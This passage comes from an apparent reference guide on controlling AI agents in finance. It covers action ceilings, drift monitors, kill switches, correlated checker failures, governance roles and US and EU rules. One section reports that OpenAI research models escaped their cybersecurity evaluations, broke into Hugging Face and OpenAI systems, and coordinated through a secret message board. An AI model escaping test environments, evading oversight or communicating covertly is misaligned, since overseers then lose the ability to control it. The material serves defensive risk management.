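| Confident error | The agent misreads a message and refunds $150 that the customer never asked for | None reliably | The rules allow the payment, the model is sure of it, and such mistakes are no more common than at approval |
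| Flawed baseline | The agent has misstated a fee rule since launch | None reliably | The monitor treats the mistake as normal, and the compliance agent may have no rule about it |
| Vendor change | A new model version pays more vague complaints | Monitoring, through the version log and replays | The new version can stay within every rule |

The kill switch is missing from the third column because it detects nothing. It turns other controls' alarms into a stop.

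The three controls leave two of the five types of failure largely uncovered. An action ceiling limits the loss from a confident error, and a review before launch is the best chance of finding a flawed baseline. Aldridge and Krawciw include both measures in their wider framework. They also warn that hard-coded controls will reliably enforce an objective even if it is wrong.

### How one control can hide a failure from another

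Suppose the refund agent requests two refunds a day that exceed the original charge, and an update raises that to 200. The gate blocks all of them, so payments look normal and a monitor that counts only payments would miss the change. The bank should therefore monitor what the agent requests as well as what the gate allows.

The same thing happens in Aldridge and Krawciw's trading experiment. After the simulated drift, the agent hits its fixed position limit in 25% of periods. The limit cuts off the largest trades, so the shortcut of halving the covariance understates true regret by 14%. The replay monitor avoids this error, and its ratio ρ rises from 0.50 to 0.58 as the limit takes effect more often. A firm can therefore use a rising ρ as a warning that a limit is restricting an agent that has changed.

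A response to one alarm can also cause another. If the bank cuts the refund ceiling from $200 to $50 while it investigates, more refunds go to staff and the agent's completed actions change. The bank should record changes to its controls in the same log as changes to the model, so that staff do not mistake the effect of their own response for further drift.

### Does an alarm lead to a stop in time?

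If a faulty agent causes harm at a steady rate r, the total harm is

harm = r × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

Detection time runs from the start of the failure to the alarm, decision time from the alarm to the order to stop, and stopping time from that order until the agent can no longer act.

In the earlier example, a faulty update cost the bank an extra $312.50 a minute, and the hourly ceiling tripped after 24 minutes, when the excess was $7,500. The excess stops there only if the software halts the agent immediately. If the ceiling instead alerts a supervisor, who takes 15 minutes to decide, and revoking the agent's access takes another five, the agent overpays for 44 minutes and the excess reaches $13,750.

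| Alarm | Who orders the stop | Total time | Excess payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly ceiling | Software, at once | 24 minutes | $7,500 |
| Hourly ceiling | Supervisor | 44 minutes | $13,750 |
| Sequential test | Software, at once | 6 minutes | About $1,800 |
| Sequential test | Supervisor | 26 minutes | About $8,000 |

The extra 20 minutes cost $6,250 with either alarm. With the faster sequential test, that is more than three quarters of the loss, so a bank that buys better detection but keeps a slow decision step wastes much of the benefit.

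The simplest remedy is to let the software halt refunds when the alarm goes off and have a person decide whether to restart them. The sequential test with a $900 threshold raises about four false alarms a year, and each would halt refunds unnecessarily. If staff need 20 minutes to check each one, about 140 disputes wait each time, which is acceptable for a refund agent.

Which part of the response is worth speeding up depends on the failure. In the fraud experiment, the alarm could come 48 days after the retraining, when the agent had wrongly declined nearly 2,000 extra customers. Another 20 minutes of delay would add less than one customer, so only faster detection would help much. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so 20 minutes cost it about $200 million. The formula doesn't help with a single forbidden payment, because all the harm occurs at once and only a check beforehand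 can prevent it.

The Regulation E deadlines run whether or not the bank's monitors have detected a problem. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a kill switch or ceiling that detects the fault on day 30 may be working as designed and still be too late for the bank to meet a deadline.

A bank can measure its response time with a drill. Morgan proposes stress tests that check whether alarms escalate, people step in and the system fails safely, though the proposal is conceptual and includes no trial results. Staff could introduce a fault into a copy of the refund agent that pays only dummy accounts, without warning the supervisor on duty. They would then time each step from the first wrong refund until the gate closes.

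### Do the controls fail independently?

Two checks that each miss 10% of bad refunds will together miss only 1% (10% of 10%) if their failures are independent. If a fifth of each check's misses instead come from a shared cause that defeats both, that cause lets through 2% of bad refunds. Each check misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and these misses overlap on 0.64% of bad refunds, so the pair misses about 2.6% in total.

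If m is each check's miss rate and s is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is

sm + ((1 − s)m)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| One half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

Adding checks does not reduce the misses that have a common cause. If a fifth of misses are shared, even ten checks would let through 2% of bad refunds. Halving the shared part would cut the rate at which two checks both miss a bad refund to 1.8%, which is lower than adding a third check would achieve.

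The three controls can fail together for several reasons. The gate enforces the compliance agent's verdicts and the action ceiling, and it carries out the first step of a stop, so a payment route that bypasses the gate escapes all of them. Drift alarms and confidence triggers may take their thresholds from the same validated period, so a flaw in that period would affect both. If the bank misreads its own written policy, the coded rules and their test cases may contain the same mistake. A single overworked team may also receive every alarm.

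Using a second language model as a checker adds another common cause of failure, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this using many models' answers to multiple-choice questions, taken from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that arises because both models are right. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The paper reports a substantial correlation, which was higher for more accurate models.

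The finding is a reason to doubt that a different model makes an independent checker. But a bank needs to know how often the checker misses an error that the agent has already made, and the study does not show this because it starts with questions that both models got wrong. The study's answers also differ in kind from those of a check that can only approve or block a refund, where two models that are both wrong always agree.

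Anthropic's comparison of its checker with human testers, described earlier, gives a rough idea of whether a model and a person tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Each of the 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command, and the checker missed about 116 of these commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if the checker and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the checker's misses. They refused only six, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

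The bank can estimate its own overlap by counting how many of its planted refunds get past both checks, but it needs a large sample. With 100 planted refunds and the miss rates above, it would have to tell one joint miss from two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it would be comparing 10 joint misses with 26.

The bank must also decide whether one alarm is enough to stop the agent. Suppose two monitors each raise four false alarms a year. If either can stop the agent, the bank will stop a healthy agent about eight times a year. If both must raise an alarm, unnecessary stops become rare, but more failures go unstopped. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 19%, because a miss by either one prevents the stop. A sensible compromise is to let one alarm lower the action ceiling and require a second for a full halt.

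### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tests whether warnings lead to a stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that escaped from its cybersecurity evaluations also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

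CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. For the signs it noticed, the failure was in the decision step, which better monitors alone would not have fixed.

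OpenAI also took days to trace the attack to its own agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company investigated internally, then asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July.

Hugging Face, a separate company, ran the defence that worked. It had its own staff and systems and could cut off access without asking OpenAI. This supports the case for independent controls, although the defence stopped the intrusion only after the agents had got in.

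The agents did not act independently of one another. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse their behaviour, and Fortune (2026) reports that the 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents collaborated through a secret message board. A bank that runs ten copies of one refund agent should not treat them as ten independent risks, especially if they can exchange messages.

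OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's analysis to events between 7 and 13 July, so their report cannot establish why warnings in earlier weeks did not lead to a stop, or how well the company responded afterwards. The evidence on both questions comes mainly from OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement after the event, and it covers only detection. OpenAI plans better monitoring and alerting, and it is centralising its incident response, which is the change most relevant to the failure to act.

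For a bank, the incident is a warning about test environments. The research model was still under evaluation, so it had no validated baseline, and the usual safeguards were weaker than in production. A refund agent under test should have no way to reach real accounts, and its alarms should go to the people who can stop the live agent.

### The Air Canada ruling

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case mentioned earlier, involved no known drift and no transaction by the chatbot. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt in November 2022 that he could apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. The airline later refused his claim.

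Air Canada argued before the tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this. He found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

As explained earlier, a drift monitor would have missed the error. Nothing would have triggered a kill switch until a customer complained, and by then it could have protected only later customers. Only a compliance agent had a real chance of preventing the harm, and only if it checked answers before customers saw them. The chatbot linked to a page that stated the correct rule, so an agent that compared the answer with that page could have found the contradiction. An agent that took its facts from the same source as the chatbot would probably have approved the answer, a common-cause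 failure of the kind described above.

It would have been simpler to test the chatbot before launch with questions whose answers staff already knew. Aldridge and Krawciw want such a review to weigh the cost of a confident wrong answer against the cost of referring the customer to a person. If a wrong answer costs $812, roughly what the tribunal awarded, and a referral costs $5, the chatbot should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below about 0.6%. The airline would have to measure that error rate on real questions, because a model's confidence can be high even when its answer is wrong.

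The award was small, but an uncorrected error affects everyone who asks the same question. Paying fifty customers with the same claim would have cost the airline about $40,000.

### The Situational Awareness fund

People chose the positions at Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024, and no agent was involved in the forced sale there. The fund had mostly bet on companies that supply chips, data centres and power for AI. Aldridge and Krawciw say it would be a stretch to claim that policy-stability monitoring or a confidence-based kill switch would have prevented the loss.

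News reports support most of their figures. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* gives the same $45 billion peak in assets and the same reported 439% return for the first half of the year. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund then sold most of its public portfolio at more than 10% below market prices, had about $10 billion left, and was down 67% for the month but up 80% for the year. These returns are consistent, because a fund that gains 439% is worth 5.39 times its starting value, and a 67% loss reduces that to 1.78 times, a gain of 78%.

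Sources differ on how much of its public portfolio the fund sold. Aldridge and Krawciw write that it sold everything, The Decoder reports nearly everything, and Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel, a larger hedge fund, bought the bulk. The figure of four times leverage is also less certain because it rests partly on social-media reports.

The principle of committing to a stop in advance carries over to AI agents. The fund reduced its positions only when its lenders demanded it. Semafor compares the case with Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 because of concentrated bets made with borrowed money.

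Waiting is expensive. For example, a fund with $100 of its own money and $300 of loans holds $400 of shares, which is four times leverage. If the shares fall by 10% to $360, only $60 of the fund's own money remains, and its leverage rises to six times even though it bought nothing. To return to four times, the fund must sell $120 of shares, a third of what it holds. If its lenders force it to sell everything at 10% below the market price, it loses another $36, more than half of what it has left.

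The stepwise reductions recommended earlier for trading agents would also suit such a fund, and Aldridge and Krawciw would want someone other than the portfolio manager to review the loss levels before a crisis. According to The Decoder, the forced sale came just before the market recovered, so a fund that sold in steps would also have missed part of the recovery. But it would have chosen the size and timing of its sales itself.

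The case also shows a weakness in how Aldridge and Krawciw decide which systems need the three controls. They rate each system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, how far a failure can spread and how often the decision policy changes. A weighted average of at least 2.5 makes the engineering controls mandatory. With equal weights, the fund scores at most 2.0, so the controls would not be mandatory even though its potential losses are large.

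Their fraud agent scores between 2.0 and 2.5, so it may also escape the requirement. This is partly because the reversibility scale is backwards. They give the agent the lowest rating, 1, because nobody can undo the harm of a wrong decline, but a low rating reduces the total. If the scale were reversed, the agent would score between 2.5 and 3.0 and would always need the controls.

Many investors held the same AI shares as the fund, so they were selling at the same time. Aldridge and Krawciw simulate this kind of crowding with two trading agents that rely partly on the same public signal. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress. They attribute the increase to the shared signal, but most of it comes from their assumption that each agent's own chance of a loss rises from 60% to 85%. Two independent agents with those chances of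 a loss would lose together 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under stress, so the shared signal adds only about three percentage points in calm markets and seven under stress.

Even a modest overlap can make a stop more expensive. If several firms' trading agents reach their loss limits on the same day and all start to sell, the combined sales may push prices down further even though each firm's controls work as designed. No firm can detect this from its own records, so each should assume in its drills that it will have to sell at a discount.

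## Who owns the controls and what supervisors ask for

Knight Capital's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and OpenAI failed to act on some of the warnings it noticed. A bank can reduce both risks by deciding in advance who approves its agents' limits, who monitors the agents, who may stop and restart them, and who audits the arrangement.

### Dividing the work

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the work among four groups. A council of senior staff from departments such as security, legal and technology, with one member from outside the organisation, sets the limits. An AI governance officer turns the limits into detailed rules. Engineers build and run the mechanisms, and outsiders such as regulators and affected customers can examine the records. In the table, the accountable group answers for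 the result and the responsible group does the work:

| Task | Council | Officer | Engineers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the agent may do | Accountable | Responsible | Responsible | Informed |
| Run tests that can block a release | Accountable | Responsible | Responsible | Consulted |
| Check each action | Informed | Accountable | Responsible | Informed |
| Monitor and trace behaviour | Informed | Accountable | Responsible | Informed |
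| Set spending limits and stops | Accountable | Responsible | Responsible | Informed |

The council approves the value ceilings, the conditions for an automatic stop and the choice of who holds the kill switch. It also hears about every automatic stop. The officer reports to the chief executive instead of the head of technology, so the person who writes the rules does not work for the person whose systems must follow them.

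The scheme has a gap, because the officer is accountable for the checks and monitors but also audits them. A bank can close it by giving the audit to its internal audit department. For the refund agent, the bank could then divide the work like this:

| Decision or task | Who proposes it or does it | Who approves it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated baseline | The agent's developers | Officer | Internal audit |
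| Refund ceilings and the cost of errors | Developers and refund managers | Council | Internal audit |
| Drift monitors | Engineers outside the development team | Officer, who sets the triggers | Internal audit, with simulated drift |
| Rules at the gate | Compliance staff and engineers | Officer | Internal audit, with planted refunds |
| Stop | Software or the supervisor on duty | Nobody | Officer, afterwards |
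| Restart | Developers, with evidence of the repair | Officer and a risk manager | Council, at its next meeting |

Stopping the refund agent should need no approval, because a short mistaken stop does far less harm than a delayed one. Restarting it is riskier, and the pressure to restart grows with the queue, so managers whose results depend on the queue should not make that decision alone.

### Why developers should not set their own limits

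An agent's developers know it best, so they are the right people to propose its limits. But they also benefit from loose limits. If the refund agent's developers raised its hourly ceiling from $20,000 to $30,000, the agent would halt less often and close more disputes without help, which would improve the team's results. A sudden failure could then cost the bank $17,500 before the ceiling stopped the agent, up from $7,500.

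Developers can also be tempted to reset the baseline. If refunds rise from 5,000 to 5,500 a day, they can stop the drift alarm by recording the new level as normal. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want the team that owns an agent's quality scores to share control of the agent's ceiling with people outside the team.

Even independent reviewers may approve whatever the developers ask for if they don't understand the proposal. Aldridge and Krawciw believe that the people responsible for governing these systems often lack the technical knowledge to specify controls for them. The bank can help reviewers by requiring the same kinds of evidence with every proposal. For the $30,000 ceiling, the developers would state how often the old ceiling had stopped the agent, how many of those stops were false alarms, and how much more a failure could cost under the new one.

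*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) separates building from enforcement more strictly. It applies control theory to single agents, the study of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to human supervision, and engineering operations to whole fleets. A central platform team owns enforcement at each of these scales, and agents can go live only through its platform.

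The platform also adjusts how much an agent may do alone according to its record. If N is the number of decisions and SLO is the target share of good ones, the agent's error budget is

B = (1 − SLO) × N

A 99.5% target allows the refund agent 50 bad decisions out of 10,000 a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. As the agent uses up this budget, the platform sends more of the agent's decisions to people. Developers can this way earn more freedom for their agent without arguing for it.

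The bank still has to find the bad decisions. Staff who reviewed 200 random disputes a day would expect to find one bad decision if the agent's error rate was on target and two if it was double the target, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Over a month they would expect 30 or 60, which are much easier to tell apart. The bank should therefore use monthly results to decide whether to expand the agent's authority, and faster alarms to decide when to restrict it.

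Failures often cross the boundaries between teams. Telukunta and colleagues studied 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents and found that 51 involved more than one of their four layers. Language models classified the failures and the first author settled disagreements between the models, so the exact share is uncertain. But even a rough majority is a good reason to make one person responsible for the whole system.

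### Override rights and timed drills

CASE calls for override rights that belong to a role, so that they pass to the next supervisor when the shift changes. It calls for switches for both the whole fleet and separate groups of agents, and for quarterly drills with recorded times. Telukunta and colleagues also want the most serious alerts to go directly to the accountable executive, because people can soften bad news as they pass it up a hierarchy.

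Without drills, they argue, human oversight can become ceremonial. They express the requirement as an inequality that must hold at the busiest moment:

V<sub>human</sub> × G ≥ V<sub>agents</sub>

Here V<sub>agents</sub> is the variety of behaviour that needs supervision, V<sub>human</sub> is the variety people can handle unaided, and G is how much software increases their capacity. Variety has no obvious unit, so a bank would have to substitute something it can count. In the earlier queue example, 250 cases an hour reached reviewers who could handle 120, so G would have to be at least 2.1. The bank would need software that more than doubles the reviewers' speed, for example by grouping similar cases. Otherwise, it would have to hire more reviewers or let the agents do less.

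Quarterly drills may be too rare to test everyone who might have to order a stop. If twelve supervisors take turns on duty and each drill tests one of them, each supervisor will take part about once every three years. Monthly drills would test each supervisor about once a year if the bank deliberately rotated which supervisor was tested. Some drills should take place at night or on holidays, when fewer experienced staff are available.

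### The 90-day plan

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a 90-day plan with separate tracks for trading and payments. A firm can run both tracks at the same time, and each ends with a report to the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee.

| Days | Trading | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | List all agents, the vendor models they use and the access available for monitoring | List all agents that can change an account or make statements customers may rely on, with their legal deadlines and any existing ceilings |
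| 31–60 | Start drift monitoring, install kill switches and add terms to vendor contracts | Review the cost matrix, then install confidence triggers, drift monitors and ceilings |
| 61–90 | Send the reward function for independent review and assess what the firm shares with competitors | Restrict the customer data that vendors receive, report shared fraud data and match alarms to legal deadlines |

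The trading track has its steps in the wrong order. The firm calibrates its monitors in the second month but submits the reward function for review only in the third. If the reviewers reject the function, the firm will have to calibrate the monitors again. The payments track avoids this by putting the review of the cost matrix first.

Ninety days is also too short for a firm that starts without data. Aldridge and Krawciw calibrated their triggers on the first 200 periods of each experiment. On a desk that takes one measurement per trading day, 200 periods last more than nine months. The plan is realistic only if the firm has already saved its agents' costs and decisions or can replay the agents on old data.

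Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a different order for a similar programme. They start with records, because an organisation needs these to show that its other controls work. They then add permissions, checks on actions and release tests, and leave spending limits and automatic stops until last. But a bank whose agents already make payments to customers should not wait for complete records before it can stop them. It could set up a manual kill switch in the first week and improve it later.

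### Deadlines in US law

Regulation E's deadlines of ten business days and 45 days for payment disputes keep running while an agent is off. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, a bank must also file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of detecting facts that may require one, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. The bank must not tell the subject that the report exists.

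An agent that screens payments makes it harder to say when the 30 days begin. Suppose the agent flags a suspicious pattern on 1 March, and nobody reads the flag until 5 April. If the flag counts as detection, the bank has already missed the deadline. The bank's lawyers should settle whether a flag counts before the agent goes live. Until they do, the safe approach is to count from the date of the flag.

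Because the bank must not tell customers that it has reported them, it should keep these reports outside the refund agent's access. If the agent can see a report, it might reveal this while explaining why a payment is late. The bank also needs to preserve the screening agent's logs, because an agent's outputs and reasoning may form part of the evidence behind a report, as Aldridge and Krawciw point out.

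### Does the Agentic Risk Score run the wrong way?

The Agentic Risk Score is the weighted average, described earlier, that Aldridge and Krawciw use to decide which systems need the engineering controls. It combines ratings from 1 to 3 for autonomy (A), reversibility (R), the spread of a failure (B) and changes in the decision policy (M), with weights that add up to one:

Score = w<sub>A</sub>A + w<sub>R</sub>R + w<sub>B</sub>B + w<sub>M</sub>M

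The controls are mandatory at 2.5 or above, a level the fraud agent may miss because its mistakes are hard to undo. The table shows the scores with equal weights, first as Aldridge and Krawciw rate each system and then with the reversibility scale turned round:

| System | Published ratings | Reversibility turned round |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agent that keeps learning | 2.5–2.75 | 2.25–2.5 |
| Fraud agent | 2.0–2.5 | 2.5–3.0 |
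| Customer-facing agent | 1.75–2.25 | 2.0–2.5 |
| News-trading strategy | 1.75–2.25 | 1.75–2.25 |
| Situational Awareness fund | 1.75–2.0 | 1.5–1.75 |
| Air Canada's chatbot | 1.25–1.75 | 1.75–2.25 |

Under the published ratings, only the trading agent among these systems always reaches 2.5, while the customer-facing category, which includes refund agents, never does. Reversing the scale corrects the fraud agent's score but lowers the trading agent's, so it only partly solves the problem.

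Aldridge and Krawciw use the reversibility scale in both directions. They give the fund a 2 or 3 for impaired reversibility but give the fraud agent a 1 for low reversibility. Elsewhere they recommend a lower action ceiling for an agent with a low reversibility rating, which implies that a low number means danger. They would need to choose one definition, such as "3 means that nobody can undo the harm", and rate every system again.

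A firm that gives reversibility a heavy weight because it cares most about irreversible harm would also exempt one of the systems most likely to cause it. A fraud agent with a reversibility rating of 1 can score at most 3 − 2w<sub>R</sub>, where w<sub>R</sub> is reversibility's share of the total weight. If that share is more than a quarter, the agent cannot reach 2.5 and is exempt.

Aldridge and Krawciw also say that the news-trading strategy would need the controls if a firm gave any material weight to the spread of failures or to dependence on vendors. But even with the highest of its published ratings, the strategy scores 2 + w<sub>B</sub>, so it reaches 2.5 only if the spread of failures gets at least half the weight. Dependence on vendors is not one of the four ratings.

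An average also lets low ratings offset a severe danger. Telukunta and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their index of how well organisations govern their agents by giving 60% of the weight to the weakest layer and 40% to the average of all four, so strength in one area cannot hide a serious gap in another. A risk score could likewise give 60% to the worst rating and 40% to the average. With 3 meaning irreversible, the fraud agent would score at least 2.8 and a refund agent that pays without approval at least 2.7, while an ordinary rules engine would stay below 2.

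A bank could make this decision without a formula by requiring all three controls for any agent that can move money or refuse a customer's payment without a person's approval. Aldridge and Krawciw describe their score as an unvalidated triage tool, so it is better suited to deciding which agents to examine first.

### How many firms have these controls?

Aldridge and Krawciw polled finance professionals on LinkedIn in May 2026. Of those who replied, 88% reported no operational governance framework for agents, and all were aware that their firm or industry used them. The respondents chose to take part, and Aldridge and Krawciw do not say how many there were.

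They suggest that the gap is probably wider than the poll shows because people interested in AI were more likely to answer. But the poll could overstate the gap if people frustrated by their firm's lack of controls were also more likely to answer. Several respondents might also work for the same firm. The poll shows that some professionals see a problem, but not how many firms have one.

Regulatory filings provide firmer evidence on the narrower question of how many investment managers that use AI have a formal governance policy. Aldridge and Krawciw examined Form ADV, the disclosure document that US investment advisers file with the SEC, for 100 of the largest money managers. Of these, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those 75 (32%) disclosed a formal governance policy. The true share could be higher, because a manager may have a policy without mentioning it in the filing. But a written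 policy does not prove that the manager has working controls. The 75 also include managers that use AI without giving it any power to act.

Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 company deployments from public descriptions and placed all of them in the lowest of their model's five bands. None showed evidence of controls over how agents affect one another. The researchers counted a control as missing if they found no public evidence of it, although companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. The scores therefore reflect what companies disclose more than what they do.

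Kelly's *AI Kill Switch Act* cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In it, 82% said their organisations had discovered AI agents they didn't know about in the past year. Only 11% said their organisations automatically blocked agents that exceeded their authority, and 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, and Kelly's company sells controls for agents, so both have an interest in the result. The 82% figure still supports starting the 90-day plan with an inventory, because a bank cannot assign an owner to an agent it has not found.

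Banks appear to have tightened their controls since these surveys. According to a Reuters report of 23 November, based mainly on unnamed sources, several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams after the Hugging Face incident to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems (Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, 2026).

Four sources told Reuters that banks were reviewing kill switches that could disconnect an agent and identify the processes it had created. Other measures, each described by a single source, included limits on how long agents can run and tests of backup processes for loans and fraud detection. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. Reuters did not name any bank in connection with these measures or say how many banks had completed them, so the extent of the change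 is unclear.

### What bank supervisors are asking

US supervisors began asking about these controls before they said what they expected. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of 13 October, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent questions to large, mid-size and smaller banks. All three declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources. The questions cover much the same ground as the controls in this reference, and a bank could prepare evidence for each:

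| Question | Evidence for the refund agent | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| What limits has the bank placed on the agent? | The refund ceilings and the record of their approval | Council |
| How does it monitor and approve actions? | Recent drift alarms and the gate's verdicts | Officer |
| Can it trace the agent's decisions? | The complete record of a refund that the examiner chooses | Engineers |
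| What prevents the agent from exceeding its authority? | Results of tests with planted refunds | Officer |
| Do people take part in important decisions? | Cases that staff refused as well as those they approved | Refund supervisors |
| How can the bank shut the agent down? | Times from the latest drills | Supervisor on duty |

The Reuters sources said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. Three weeks later, the OCC issued the framework for examiners described at the start, which also creates no new requirements. A bank that waits for detailed rules may therefore face an examination before it receives them.

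European supervisors have put more emphasis on recovery. In July the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against cyberattacks that use AI, including better backups. One source told Reuters that supervisors were also asking euro zone banks to map their use of AI, including by outside providers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

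### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general legal requirement for a kill switch. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

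The EU has postponed the August 2026 start date that Telukunta and colleagues give for Article 14. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

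Article 14 will probably not cover most of the agents discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. It does not mention trading or refunds. A bank in the EU would need to comply if it used an agent to decide who gets a loan, but it could probably run the refund agent without meeting the high-risk requirements.

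US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. As Kelly describes it, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system threatened catastrophic harm. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

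Kelly says the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million from systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. It would therefore not require a bank that licenses a model to build a kill switch. The bank would still need its own kill switch and a backup, because a shutdown order could cut off its model, much as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 did for its users. Kelly describes the version introduced in Congress, so a bank's lawyers should check the official text and the bill's progress before relying on this summary.

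### Crowding and market-wide switches

Even a bank that meets every legal requirement can suffer from the crowding described earlier. Suppose investors trade $400 million of a company's shares each day, and one fund's emergency plan is to sell $20 million of them. The market can probably absorb that sale, which is 5% of a day's trading. If nine competitors have trained agents on the same news and hold the same position, the combined sale is $200 million, or half a day's trading, even though each fund's records show a sale of only 5%.

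In August 2007, losses spread among quantitative funds using human-designed strategies. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research by Khandani and Lo, who found that one or more large funds were forced to sell, and that falling prices alone spread the losses to similar funds with no formal connection to them.

Fraud screens can become crowded too, because banks share lists of suspected fraudsters and buy scores from a few vendors. One faulty update could lead many banks to decline the same honest customers on the same day. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want firms to tell supervisors which shared data and vendors their agents rely on, and roughly how much weight each carries. Each bank could estimate its own dependence, but someone would have to collect the answers to see how much they overlapped.

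Their crowding simulation explains the idea but does not measure the danger. It gives each of two trading agents a return of

r<sub>i</sub> = μ + βF + √(1 − β²) ε<sub>i</sub>

where μ is the average return, F is a signal that both agents use, ε<sub>i</sub> is random variation specific to one agent, and β is how much the agents depend on the shared signal. F and ε<sub>i</sub> each have a variance of 1, so the variance of either agent's return is β² + (1 − β²) = 1, whatever the value of β. A firm that looked only at its own returns would see the same pattern with no crowding as with extreme crowding. If it could measure the shared signal, it could estimate its own dependence, but it still wouldn't know how much its competitors relied on the same signal.

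The joint-loss figures quoted earlier, 39.2% in calm markets and 79.3% under stress, were targets that Aldridge and Krawciw chose before they ran the simulation. They fixed each agent's own chance of a loss, then solved for the β values that would produce those targets, which were about 0.46 and 0.90. A million runs of the model with those values gave 39.1% and 79.2%, which confirms only that they solved the equations correctly. They present the exercise as a reconstruction of reported figures and do not claim to recover the original, unpublished method.

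Other assumptions fit the targets equally well. For example, two independent agents would produce the same figures if each lost money about 63% of the time in calm markets and 89% under stress.

Supervisors are studying the same risk with their own simulations. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed it at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features of agents could cause herding. They are also considering whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide.

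Breeden said firms currently use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". She described options under study but gave no design or date.

A market-wide switch could use information no single firm has, such as the total volume of sales across all firms. But it would also stop traders whose agents were working properly, including those willing to buy while others had to sell. And it would leave every fund's positions and loans in place, so the selling could resume as soon as the market reopened.
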